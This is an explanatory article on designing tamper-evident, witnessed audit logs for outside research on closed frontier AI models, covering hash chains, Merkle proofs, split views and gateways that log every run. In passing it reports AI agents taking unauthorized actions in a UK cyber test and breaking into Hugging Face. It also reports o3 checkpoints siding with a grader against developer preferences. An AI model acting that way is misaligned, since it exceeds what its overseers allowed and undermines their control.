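# Tamper-evident audit logs of research on closed AI models

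## What is an audit log of researcher activity for?

An audit log of researcher activity is a record of what researchers did with an AI model on a computer system that someone else controls: the questions they asked, the scripts they ran and the files they took away. Such logs matter mainly for closed models. A language model consists largely of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models secret. Anyone with a copy could run the model without permission or train its safeguards away. Outside researchers who want to study one of these models closely therefore have to work in a weight-holding environment, a controlled system where they can use the model but may not take the weights away. The party that runs the environment, often the developer, is the host.

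This arrangement prevents outsiders from checking a scientific result in the ordinary way, by repeating the work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out while working toward an answer). Nobody without the same access can repeat those tests. The companies decided which non-public evidence could appear in the public report, although METR says they had no editorial control. METR also says that, except where the report notes otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but a scientist, reviewer or journal without access cannot check it.

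Often what a peer lacks is simply a count of runs, where a run is one execution of a script or a set of queries, finished or not. Suppose a team looks for some alarming behaviour that the model does not in fact have, and that each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over N independent runs, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^N

which comes to 5% for one run and about 64% for twenty. If the team publishes one positive run and stays silent about the rest, readers will take the result for a one-in-twenty fluke at worst, when the odds of getting something publishable were nearly two in three. This is selective reporting: publishing some runs, measures or conditions and leaving out others because of their results. It need not involve bad faith. Researchers throw out runs for reasons that seem good at the time, such as a bug or an odd setting, and those reasons tend to look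 better when the result was disappointing.

Some evaluators do report the total number of runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded 19 unauthorized actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 runs during a cyber test, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Readers need the total to judge how common such runs were, but they have only the institute's word for it.

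### What researchers can do in the environment

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) sorts model access into three levels of depth. With black-box access, a researcher sends queries and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds log-probabilities, which show how likely each possible next word fragment was, and some activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while it processes an input. It also allows fine-tuning, which is further training on data the researcher supplies. With white-box access, the researcher can read and change all the activations and can see the gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would alter the model's error. Most third-party evaluations are still black-box, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

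Deeper access makes the log more complicated. A query produces a text prompt and answer, but a study of activations can produce files too large to keep for long. Fine-tuning creates a new model, so the log must then record which version each run used, or "queried the model" becomes ambiguous. Deeper access also creates more risks for the host. For example, Charnock and colleagues point out that an outsider can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture.

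Outside evaluators also have little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations, yet Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most. A team with so little time will repeat fewer of its tests, so its log will be sparse even if the team is honest.

### Who might cheat

The host wants to keep the weights from leaving its control, and presumably also wants favourable findings. It has several lawful ways to influence those findings. It chooses who gets access. Anthropic left the UK institute out of pre-release testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, though eWeek reports that the company was working to widen access. The host also negotiates which questions researchers investigate. In summer 2026 METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.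 According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), METR's staff spent six days on OpenAI's premises and worked from roughly 1,300 transcripts, under an agreed scope that left out how the behaviour had arisen in training. Finally, the host builds the tools. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a case study of software from the nonprofit OpenMined, warns that a company with a custom interface can define which audits the interface supports, and that the model under audit may come to differ from the one in production.

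Cheating would mean giving researchers a tamer model than the one on sale, or quietly dropping the runs that went badly, and none of the above does that. Private testing in bulk does happen. MINT Research cites a count of 27 private variants that Meta tested in the lead-up to its Llama 4 release. A score means something different if it is the best of 27 than if only one variant was tested.

Researchers want publishable results, and most of them want the host to invite them back. The wish to publish tempts them to try many variants and report the one that worked, or to write the hypothesis after seeing the data. The wish to return tempts them to leave out whatever would embarrass the host. A complete log provides a check on this behavior, but researchers also have a legitimate interest in privacy, which people designing logs can easily forget. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective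 external evaluation* (2025) argues that when evaluators lack privacy, it is hard to trust their independence or their results. If the host holds the log and reads the queries as they arrive, it can learn what a test is designed to detect and prepare the next model to pass it.

Peers want to know whether to believe the paper, but they could also misuse the log. A rival with full access could steal unpublished ideas or discredit a sound result by picking out a few harmless failed runs.

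The log operator, whoever keeps the record, could also leave entries out, backdate them, or show different copies to different readers. In many arrangements the operator will be the host's own staff, who have a stake in the outcome. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), a research assistant that runs on a scientist's own computer, has a small version of this problem. Its AI agent keeps a notebook of its own work, but the surrounding application compiles a separate provenance log by watching what the agent does, and the agent cannot alter that log. This guards against tampering by the agent, but less against tampering by the scientist, who owns the computer that both programs run on.

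A reassuring safety finding suits the host company, and it may also suit a research team that hopes for a second visit. Only these two parties know how many runs there were. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI agents that do research, similarly treats both the claimant and the producer of the evidence as potentially strategic. It has an independent authority anchor the records before a run begins. These records can then expose unreported runs, a swapped model, an early look at private scores, or altered evidence.

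### Guarding the weights and guarding the reader

Hosts already log a good deal for security, to protect the model's weights from researchers. Scientific logging would instead protect readers from misreporting by the researcher or the host. People tend to conflate the two kinds of logging, which collect some of the same data.

Security teams and peers look for different things in an audit log. If a researcher starts a run, sees the early numbers going the wrong way and stops it after ten minutes, the security team sees nothing of concern, because no files were taken and there were few queries. For a peer judging the finding, that run may be the most telling entry in the log. A login at three in the morning from an unfamiliar address would alarm the security team but wouldn't help the peer judge the finding.

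Policy writing on access has mostly focused on security. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, called for vetting researchers and monitoring their access to protect security and privacy. Charnock and colleagues list audit trails, which record who connected to a server and what they did there, among the safeguards against leaks. They also address selective reporting by developers, but their remedy is stable access to the same model, so that outsiders can repeat the runs.

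The most detailed recommendations come from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, and was supported by Google. It matches controls to risks. It lists "session logging and review" under model theft, as a joint duty of the developer and evaluator. It lists "query pattern review" under capability reconstruction, its term for an adversary learning enough about a developer's methods to build something similar, and gives that duty to the developer alone. Both controls serve security, and the framework does not propose using logs to check what researchers or hosts later publish.

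Two of the contractual controls that Hurel and colleagues propose in their paper on security risks could work against scientific logging. The first requires data destruction, to guard against model theft. The second strictly prohibits "distillation-style" data logging by evaluators, to guard against capability reconstruction. Distillation is the practice of training one model on another's outputs. The paper also calls for evaluators to have policies for storing and retaining transcripts, so destruction need not be immediate. But once a team has destroyed its transcripts, it cannot show them to a sceptical reviewer two years later unless someone else kept a copy.

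The host's security records probably already contain much of the data needed for a scientific log. To make them useful to peers, the host would have to keep them longer, link entries to published claims and let someone outside the company inspect them. It would also have to give outsiders a reason to trust them. The host trusts its security log because it keeps the log itself, but that gives peers a reason to doubt it.

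### Hashes, signatures, enclaves and plans

A tamper-evident log lets outsiders detect alterations, even if nobody can prevent them. The basic tool is the hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. The hash has the same length whether the file is a sentence or a set of model weights, and changing a single comma gives a completely different hash. With a good formula, nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a hash.

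A hash can stand in for a file that has to stay secret or is too large to share. The evidence package for *ReplayAudit* (2026), a prototype for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, leaves out 172 large files of model weights and training state but lists their hashes. Anyone who later obtains one of those files can use its hash to confirm that it is the right one. Until then, a reader can inspect the recorded decisions and recompute the reported summaries, but cannot rerun every audit. Other researchers checking a team's work on a closed model would be in much the same position, even with an excellent log.

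To create a digital signature, the signer combines the file's hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that this signer approved this exact file. A false statement can have a valid signature, but the signer can't later change the statement or deny having made it.

An enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or change. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, about which software the enclave is running. In the design of *Attestable Audits* (2025), the attestation includes hashes of the model's weights and of the audit code, so a reader could tell whether two audits used the same model without seeing that model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a practical use of the technique, a test of a Gemini model in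 which evaluators never saw the weights and Google never saw the prompts.

Preregistration means that researchers record their hypothesis and analysis plan before they see results. It is older than these audit logs and needs no special hardware. Peers need the plan to see which run the team meant to count, and they also need the log to see how many other things the team tried.

### Adoption by late 2026

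Outside access grew quickly in the autumn of 2026. In October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team, which will publish its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

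The new agreements provide for some openness. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out what Transluce staff will assess over six weeks and what they expect to publish. Both help readers, who will know what the evaluators could not look at, but neither provides a list of what the evaluators did.

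As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that any frontier developer or safety institute publishes a full record of outside researchers' activity or places one in escrow (sealed, with terms for who may open it and when). A confidential escrow could exist, but it would be of little use to peers who did not know to ask for it.

Existing commitments fall well short of such a record. Guidance from an international network of safety institutes, published by UK AISI, says that reporting should let others replicate the results, which is hard when they can't access the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy 50% on third-party replication, because the policy promised to release key evaluation materials but did not require anyone to reproduce the results. MINT Research reports that an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require the largest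 developers to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and to publish summaries of them.

The working precedent is OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English patient records, which publishes a log of the analyses that researchers run on it. Audit logs for AI models are mostly prototypes, and their builders have tended to test them where nothing needed to be kept secret. For example, the experiments in *ReplayAudit* used only public datasets and models whose weights anyone can download.

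## How does a log reveal that it was altered?

A host that keeps its own log can edit it, and passwords don't prevent this because the host has them. Hashes can link the entries so that an edit to any of them changes one short value at the end. Storing that value where the host cannot reach it makes such edits detectable. Engineers developed these methods, which are not specific to AI, for server logs and web security.

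### Hash chains and disappearing keys

In a hash chain, every entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose a research log has 100 entries and somebody rewrites entry 40, which records a test that went badly. Entry 41 still contains the hash of the old entry 40, which doesn't match the hash of the new one. The person can update entry 41, but that changes entry 41's own hash, so they must also update entry 42, and so on up to entry 100.

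A computer can recompute sixty hashes in far less than a second. The new chain is well-formed and says the test at entry 40 went fine, so nobody who sees only this version can tell that it was altered. A reader can detect the change only if the keeper shared a hash from the old chain before altering it and the reader kept that hash. The last hash is the best one to keep because it depends on every entry.

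Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) deals with a milder case, in which the machine is trustworthy at first but an attacker may later take it over. The machine starts with a secret key, A0, shared with a trusted computer elsewhere. When it writes entry 40, it computes the latest hash in the chain and authenticates it with a code that only a holder of the current key, A40, can produce. It then computes the next key, A41, by hashing A40, and erases A40.

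An intruder who breaks in after entry 100 finds only the key for entry 101. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so the intruder cannot recover A40 or forge entry 40. The intruder can still delete old entries, but the trusted computer can work out every key from A0 and will detect the gap when the machines next connect.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that log entries written after a break-in can't be trusted, because the intruder controls what the machine writes. They also acknowledge that cryptography can reveal a deletion but can't prevent one. Prevention requires hardware that can't erase entries, and they cite Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

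A host that logs this way can show that a hacker or disgruntled employee who tampered with the log this month did not alter last month's entries. This gives little assurance to a peer who distrusts the host, because a host that plans to cheat can keep a copy of the key A0 and use it to forge stamps. Anyone who checks the stamps also needs A0, and so could forge them too. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter object that shared-key schemes in general do not suit public audits, because the public cannot verify them.

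One of Schneier and Kelsey's extensions comes closer to what peers need because it lets several machines record each other's latest hashes in their own logs. To hide a change to one log, its keeper would have to rewrite the others as well. Two competing AI developers could record hashes of each other's research logs this way with almost no effort.

### From chains to trees

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) does not assume that the logger, which alone writes and signs the log, was ever trustworthy. Each time the logger adds an event, it must publish a signed commitment to the whole log so far, called a tree head in later systems. Auditors collect these commitments and can then demand proof that a given event is in the log, and that the current log contains everything in an earlier version, unchanged.

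The design protects an event even if the person who submitted it later conspires with the logger to remove it, so it would cover a failed run that both the host and the visiting team want to erase. This protection holds only if the team passes the commitment to auditors immediately, before it has a reason to change its mind, and at least one auditor is incorruptible.

A hash chain could support the same proofs, but auditors would have to examine every event in between. Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed 3 kilobytes of evidence to prove that a randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million. They estimate that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

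The best-known use of such trees is Certificate Transparency. A web certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a website. If a company that issues certificates is careless or corrupt, an impostor can get a certificate for somebody else's site, and browsers will accept it. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public append-only logs, where a site's owner can spot one they never requested. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, first specified the system in RFC 6962. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling replaced that document in 2021 with *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), which has experimental status. They describe only certificates but note that the mechanism would work for any binary data.

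When a certificate log accepts a submission, it returns a signed timestamp, which in effect commits the log's operator to including the certificate. If the certificate is later missing from the log, whoever holds the timestamp has evidence against the operator. A research team could get the same kind of signed timestamp for every run.

### A log with eight entries

Suppose a log holds eight entries, one for each run of an experiment. The log software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. This structure is a Merkle tree:

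```
                    head
               /            \
          h1234              h5678
         /     \            /     \
      h12       h34      h56       h78
      / \       / \      / \       / \
    h1   h2   h3   h4  h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Here h3 is the hash of entry 3, h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 together, and so on. Under RFC 9162, the software also puts a 0 in front of an entry before hashing it, and a 1 in front of a pair of hashes. Otherwise somebody could pass off a pair of hashes from the middle of the tree as an entry.

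The host signs the tree head, which consists of the hash at the top, the number of entries and the time. A peer who wants to check the log later needs to keep only the signed tree head.

Now suppose the host wants to prove to a peer that entry 3 is in the log. It sends entry 3 and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The peer computes:

```
h3    = H(0, entry 3)
h34   = H(1, h3, h4)
h1234 = H(1, h12, h34)
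head  = H(1, h1234, h5678)
```

If the last line matches the signed head, entry 3 is in the tree. This is an inclusion proof, and the peer can check it without seeing the other seven entries. If the host had changed entry 3, h3 would be different, and so would every line below it. A false entry could give the right head only if the host found two inputs with the same hash.

The experiment continues, and four more runs bring the log to twelve entries. RFC 9162 splits a tree at the largest power of two below its size, here eight, so the whole old tree becomes the left half of the new one. The host sends a single hash, covering entries 9 to 12, and the peer computes:

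```
new head = H(1, old head, h9-12)
```

In a consistency proof, the peer computes with the old head from their own records, not the host's. If the result matches the new signed head, the new log begins with the same eight entries in the same order.

The calculation is slightly less regular when the number of entries isn't a power of two, as it usually isn't. Suppose another peer saved a head when the log had six entries and wants to check it against the head for eight. The host sends h1234, h56 and h78. The peer hashes h1234 with h56, which should give the six-entry head. The peer then hashes h56 with h78, and hashes h1234 with the result, which should give the eight-entry head. If both heads match, the first six entries cannot have changed, because the same h1234 and h56 went into both calculations.

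Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A log reaches about a million entries after 20 doublings, so its proof takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A hash chain of the same length could need up to 32 megabytes. Consistency proofs are about as short. For a log of n entries, Laurie and colleagues put the maximum number of hashes at log2(n), rounded up, plus one.

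Tamper-evident logging is also fast enough for this use. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, more than most visiting research teams would generate.

Storage is a more serious problem, especially for activation files. Crosby and Wallach's design partly solves it by attaching attributes to events, so that a logger can delete old events under an agreed rule and still prove that it deleted nothing else. For example, a host and its peers could agree to delete activation files after a year but keep records of runs permanently.

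### Two logs for two readers

None of these proofs stops a host from keeping two logs and showing them to different readers, which is called a split view. Suppose one log contains all sixty runs of an experiment, and another contains only the forty that went well. The host shows the first to a regulator and the second to a journal. Both are proper Merkle trees with valid signatures, and every proof that either reader requests is valid. Laurie and colleagues concede that a split view evades the auditing in their specification and that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party, but they leave the remedy to others.

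The remedy is to compare tree heads. If the regulator and the journal ask for a consistency proof between their two heads, the host cannot produce one. Because the host signed both heads, they can show the pair to anyone as evidence. Crosby and Wallach suggest either a gossip protocol, in which clients and auditors pass heads among themselves, or publishing the heads where everybody sees the same value. But the peers who want to check a paper on a closed model may be strangers in different countries, reading it years apart, so they are unlikely to exchange heads.

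A witness can compare tree heads for the log's users. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a witness that keeps the last tree head it signed for each log. When it receives a new head, it checks the consistency proof between the two and countersigns the new head only if the proof is valid. One honest witness is enough to establish that entries were only added to the log it saw, never changed or removed.

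One witness is not enough to rule out a split view if readers will accept a signature from any of several. The host could show one version to one witness and another version to the next. Readers therefore insist on a quorum: at least N signatures from a fixed list of M witnesses. Any two groups of N witnesses have at least

2N − M

members in common. An honest witness never signs two incompatible heads, so a host that wants a quorum for both versions must corrupt every witness in the overlap. If readers require three signatures out of five, one corrupt witness could be enough. If they require four out of five, the host needs three. If they settle for two out of four, it needs none at all, because it can show each version to a different pair.

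Witnesses countersign a log without looking at its entries. This suits secret research, because a witness learns little more than the log's size and growth rate. But a false certificate or a fabricated run can go undetected in a perfectly kept log until somebody reads it. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* distinguishes checks on the operator from checks on the entries, and warns that people who have done some of the checks tend to believe they have verified the log.

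### Witnesses and standards in 2026

In late 2026, a host looking for witnesses for a research log would find several, but few that offer a production service. In April, Google's TrustFabric team was running witnesses for development and staging (a rehearsal for live service) and was still preparing one for production. In November, IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* listed a testing witness, a staging witness, and a production witness that was under construction with no launch date. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns users to expect bugs.

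Witnesses seem to have enough capacity, since IPng Networks has tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs. Independent witnesses are harder to find. Trusted custodians keep the 15 small devices in the ArmoredWitness network, but transparency.dev acknowledges that a single team, Google's TrustFabric, operates them and backs them with its reputation. If Google hosted a research log, peers would have good reason to discount those devices' signatures.

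Sigsum, a free log system for signed software releases, has a production policy with two logs and three witnesses. Rudberg (2026), in *Named policies for Sigsum*, points out the weakness that the three separate companies running the witnesses have the same parent company. A host that wanted to show a split view might therefore need to persuade only the parent company, instead of corrupting witnesses separately.

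*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) generalises Certificate Transparency to signed statements of any kind. The IETF published this architecture, known as SCITT, in June as RFC 9943. RFC 9943 is a proposed standard, which is a firmer status than RFC 9162 has.

In SCITT, an issuer signs a statement, for example about a software release or a test result. A transparency service checks the signature, adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt, which contains a signed inclusion proof that anyone can check offline. The sample receipt in the specification, for the last entry in a log of eight, contains three hashes, like the proof for entry 3 above.

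Much of this would suit research logs. An issuer can register the hash of a statement that is too large or too sensitive to send. The service must also log its rules for accepting statements, so it cannot quietly change them. But Birkholz and colleagues point out that registration proves only that an issuer made a statement, and the statement may be false. Issuers can also register some statements and hold back others, so readers should refuse any that come without a receipt. And the log need not list statements in the order issuers signed them, unless the service's rules require it.

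If a service's signing key is stolen, the rules allow the operator to roll the log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts under a new key. This is sensible after a real theft, but a host that runs the service itself could falsely claim a theft to remove entries it regretted. Peers and witnesses who had kept tree heads from after that point would at least know that the host had discarded entries.

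In July 2026, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* listed 14 related drafts, which are individual proposals for extensions rather than the working group's own documents. Eight of them concerned AI, most often records of what AI agents do. Judging by their titles, none covers the activity of people who study a model.

### How real logs have failed

Certificate logs have broken several times, and the cases documented here look like accidents. In 2021 a monitoring service recomputed the tree head of the Yeti 2022 log from about 65.6 million entries and got a different hash from the one the operator had signed. A single bit in one entry's hash had flipped before the signing. The operator could not repair the log, because doing so would have required finding a certificate whose hash was the flipped value.

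DigiCert (2023) reported that a flipped bit had altered the public key in one entry of its Nessie2024 log, so the entry no longer matched the advance copy of the certificate stored alongside it. The tree could not reveal the error because the signed heads already covered the damaged entry, and the proofs for it would have been valid. Andrew Ayer reported the error to a public mailing list. DigiCert could not correct the entry without contradicting heads it had already signed, so it retired the log.

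Software bugs can do similar damage. *Retire halloumi2026h2* (van Pelt, 2025) records that a bug put incorrect data into the tree at two entries, and the operators retired that log as well.

A research log would need to allow for such accidents. Researchers mislabel runs, and the host cannot change the label afterward, so corrections have to be new entries that point to the old ones. If the host has to abandon a damaged log, it should record the old log's final tree head at the start of the new one. Otherwise the host could use a hardware fault as an excuse to discard unfavorable records.

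Another failure involved signed timestamps. In January 2022, an old DigiCert log, CT1, published 1,780 new entries while it was being shut down. According to a message in *Retiring DigiCert Log Server (aka "CT1") in Chrome*, valid timestamps for those entries had been circulating for seven days, during which no monitor could read the entries. A signed timestamp is only the log operator's promise to include an entry, so a peer who receives one should still ask for the inclusion proof.

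### Google's log for Private AI Compute

At least one deployed AI service, Google's Private AI Compute, has a log of this general kind. The service processes data from people's phones on Google's servers and aims to keep the data as private as if it had never left the phone. Its transparency log, T-Log, records metadata about the software that Google builds for those servers. Google also publishes a hash of each server program before the program handles any traffic.

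T-Log records server software. It could help a peer find out which programs Google had approved at the time of a study, but it has no entries for experiments or their results.

At Google's request, the security firm NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing and reporting on the wider system. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, found several gaps in how auditors would use T-Log. Auditors needed access to Google's internal systems, so nobody could verify the software without Google's permission. The instructions did not explain how to check that a signing key was genuine, so an auditor who followed them would have accepted any key. Some programs also seemed to depend on configuration files that T-Log did not track. In a study of a language model, such a file might switch a safety filter on or off.

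Anderson and colleagues also found a small flaw in how Google computed one of its hashes. To identify a set of keys, Google joined three pieces of text with spaces and hashed the result. A configuration named "alice bob" with a key named "charlie" would therefore get the same hash as a configuration named "alice" with a key named "bob charlie". They thought the impact was minimal. But if a research log joined the name of a run and its settings in this way, two different runs could have the same hash, and a host could later claim that the hash recorded either one.

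Google says it has fixed some flaws in its checking tool and will let outside experts inspect evidence of what the servers run. The reviewers judged that the system protects users well against rogue employees, but that Google could still expose user data if it decided to as an organisation. For a peer reading a safety finding about the host's own model, the main worry is the host organisation itself, so a research log would need witnesses the host does not control.

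### What a witnessed tree head guarantees

The log's proofs protect a run only after witnesses sign a tree head that includes it. If witnesses sign one head a day, the host can remove an embarrassing morning run before the evening signing, and no later proof will reveal the removal. Crosby and Wallach therefore insist on frequent auditing. A signed receipt held by the researcher also helps, unless the researcher wants the run removed too.

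Suppose a peer holds a tree head for a log of 5,000 entries, and a quorum of witnesses countersigned it on 1 March. A year later the host produces entry 40 with a valid inclusion proof. The peer then knows that entry 40 was in the log in this form on 1 March. If the host also supplies a consistency proof up to the present, the peer knows that the current log still begins with the same 5,000 entries in the same order. The host may have destroyed the transcript that entry 40 refers to, but it cannot substitute a different one if the entry contains the transcript's hash.

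This assumes that the hash function is sound and that too few witnesses are corrupt to support a split view. If so, what the host logged has not changed since the witnessed tree head, but the log can't be used to detect actions that were never recorded in it.

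## How can a log capture everything done with the weights?

Suppose the team behind the eight-entry log did a ninth run and nobody logged it. The log would still pass every check, because an omission, unlike tampering, breaks no hash. Checking the finished log therefore cannot establish completeness, meaning that every relevant action in the environment has an entry. The environment has to be designed to ensure it.

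Developers of recording tools have had much more success detecting tampering than ensuring that logs are complete. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) edited, reordered, deleted or inserted entries in a small hash-chained log in 2,000 trials, and the software detected every change. Nakrani acknowledges that any hash chain should do this. But the design assumes that whoever records the events does so honestly.

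Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) also measured the completeness of *NovaFabric*, which records what AI agents do and so would suit a study in which an agent runs the experiments. In the tests, it rejected all three kinds of tampering and recorded every expected call to a model, as well as every expected call to an outside tool through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. But over ten test scenarios it captured only about 65% of the kinds of evidence that each scenario should have produced, because it doesn't yet record some categories of event. Seyedkazemi Ardebili could calculate this figure only because each scenario came with a list of the evidence to expect, which a peer reading the log of a real study doesn't have.

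### What belongs in an entry

Some facts apply to a whole study, and the log needs to record them only once. *Audit Cards* (2025) reviewed existing reports of AI evaluations and found that most omitted the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the level and type of access they had. Other facts can change from one run to the next, so every entry needs them:

| Field | What a peer can check with it |
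|---|---|
| Who acted | Whether the authors, the host's staff or an AI agent did the run |
| Plan in force | Whether the team had said beforehand that this run would count |
| Hash of the weights | Whether two runs used the same model |
| Hash of the code | Whether the team changed its script after a bad result |
| Hash of the container (the packaged software the code runs in) | Whether a software update could explain a different result |
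| Hash of the data | Whether every run used the same prompts |
| Random seeds | Whether the team tried several and kept the best |
| Settings | Whether a filter, a hidden instruction or a length limit affected the answers |
| Outputs | Whether the published figures follow from what the model produced |
| Errors | Whether missing answers distort the score |
| Start, end and reason for stopping | Which runs somebody cut short |
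| Exports | What left the environment, and when |

The hash of the weights matters because one model name can refer to several different models. MINT Research describes an experiment in which Apollo Research tested checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from one training run of OpenAI's o3. In a scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier checkpoint sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 40% of the time, and a late one 87% of the time. A paper that reported either number as a result for "o3" would be accurate but not very informative unless it identified the checkpoint.

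Tests of the *Attestable Audits* design, which I describe below, show why errors and seeds matter. One model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, or 57.4% when the researchers excluded answers their software couldn't parse. Both scoring methods are reasonable, but a peer needs the unparsed answers to see how much the choice mattered. The researchers also skipped prompts that were too long for the model, so a full log entry would list those.

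The same compressed model scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% in three hardware set-ups, and *Attestable Audits* attributes such differences to randomness in how the model picks its words. A team could gain a few points just by rerunning the test until it got a score it liked.

Peers could also use recorded outputs to check, without the weights, that a team's analysis code produces the published table. In what Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls mocked replay, NovaFabric reruns a job using the model's stored answers instead of the model. In the ten scenarios tested, the replay never called a live model. But only 2 of 10 workloads that used tools ran to completion, because NovaFabric did not supply stored answers for the tools.

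### One job can hide a thousand tests

Suppose a researcher submits a script that sends 1,000 prompts to a model, scores each answer for signs of deception, and prints only the highest-scoring one. The log will contain one entry with one output, so a peer who counts entries will think the team ran only one test. Even if all 1,000 answers are harmless, if each has a 5% chance of looking deceptive, about 50 will be false alarms, and the script will print one of them.

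A peer who can read the script will see that it tests 1,000 prompts and keeps the best. But code alone doesn't always reveal the number of attempts. Consider this script:

```
best = 0
while best < 0.9:
    prompt = next_variant(prompt)
    best = max(best, score(model(prompt)))
print(prompt, best)
```

A researcher's code might try one prompt variant after another until an answer scores at least 0.9. The code and its hash are the same whether this takes 3 attempts or 30,000. A peer reading the code can see that it runs a search, but needs the intermediate results to know how many attempts it made. An AI agent makes the problem worse, because the researcher's code may contain little more than an instruction to find a prompt that makes the model lie, and the agent decides what to try.

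The environment should therefore record every call to the model, using software that the researcher's script can't bypass. This needn't slow the research down much. Nakrani measured an overhead of about 22 microseconds per event, or about a fiftieth of a second for 1,000 prompts, while a single model call typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. To keep the main log short, the environment could put the calls from each job in a small Merkle tree and include that tree's top hash in the job's entry.

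A host could record even finer detail. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* calls for evidence that identifies every forward pass, which is a single trip of an input through the network. A language model usually runs one forward pass for each word fragment it writes. The proposal is meant for arms-control agreements between hostile states, and one record per call could be enough for most research logs. White-box studies need finer records because a researcher may alter the model's activations between passes.

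Counting calls can also overstate the number of tests. A benchmark with 1,000 questions produces 1,000 calls, but it is one test. The log should therefore link each call to its job, and each job to the plan it served.

AuditWeave has links of this kind, so a reviewer can start from a conclusion and trace it back to its evidence. This works well for checking a published number but poorly for finding selective reporting, because the links lead only to runs that contributed to the conclusion. A peer looking for discarded runs has to start with the full list of jobs and find out what happened to each one.

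### No entry, no run

The most reliable way to log every run is to make it impossible to run anything without creating an entry. The host can encrypt the stored weights and give the key to a single program, the gateway, which handles every request from researchers. This works only if there is no other way to reach the weights, such as a remote login for maintenance or a spare copy on a test server. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes enclaves that need an operating system with the keyboard, mouse, screen and remote login disabled.

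The gateway should write a log entry before it starts a job. It already has the requester's identity, the plan that applies, and the hashes, seeds and settings, so it can send these to the log and unlock the weights only after it gets a receipt. When the job finishes, the gateway adds a second entry with the outputs or the error message. If a researcher stops the job early, the first entry is already in the log, and peers can see that the job has no normal ending and ask what happened.

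The gateway can also control exports by releasing a table or file only after logging its hash and attaching an inclusion proof. A journal could then refuse any figure that arrives without this proof. This would tie every published figure to a logged run and make unlogged work much harder to publish, though it wouldn't show that the team had reported all its runs.

Under these rules, the gateway has to refuse new runs if the log goes offline, since otherwise the host could avoid logging by unplugging the log. A slow log would also delay the research. In a test of NovaFabric with 314 machines in ten regions, the part of the system that receives records lost none, but could accept only about 62 a second, and the slowest 1% of requests took at least 27 seconds. One visiting team is unlikely to produce that much traffic by hand, though a large group of AI agents could.

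Nobody seems to have built all of this for research on a frontier model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar system in which evaluators study a model's internal computations inside an enclave and a controlled pipeline limits what they can take out. It describes the enclave technology as ready for production, but the tools for studying the model still need to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that companies and evaluators have not put in place all the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible.

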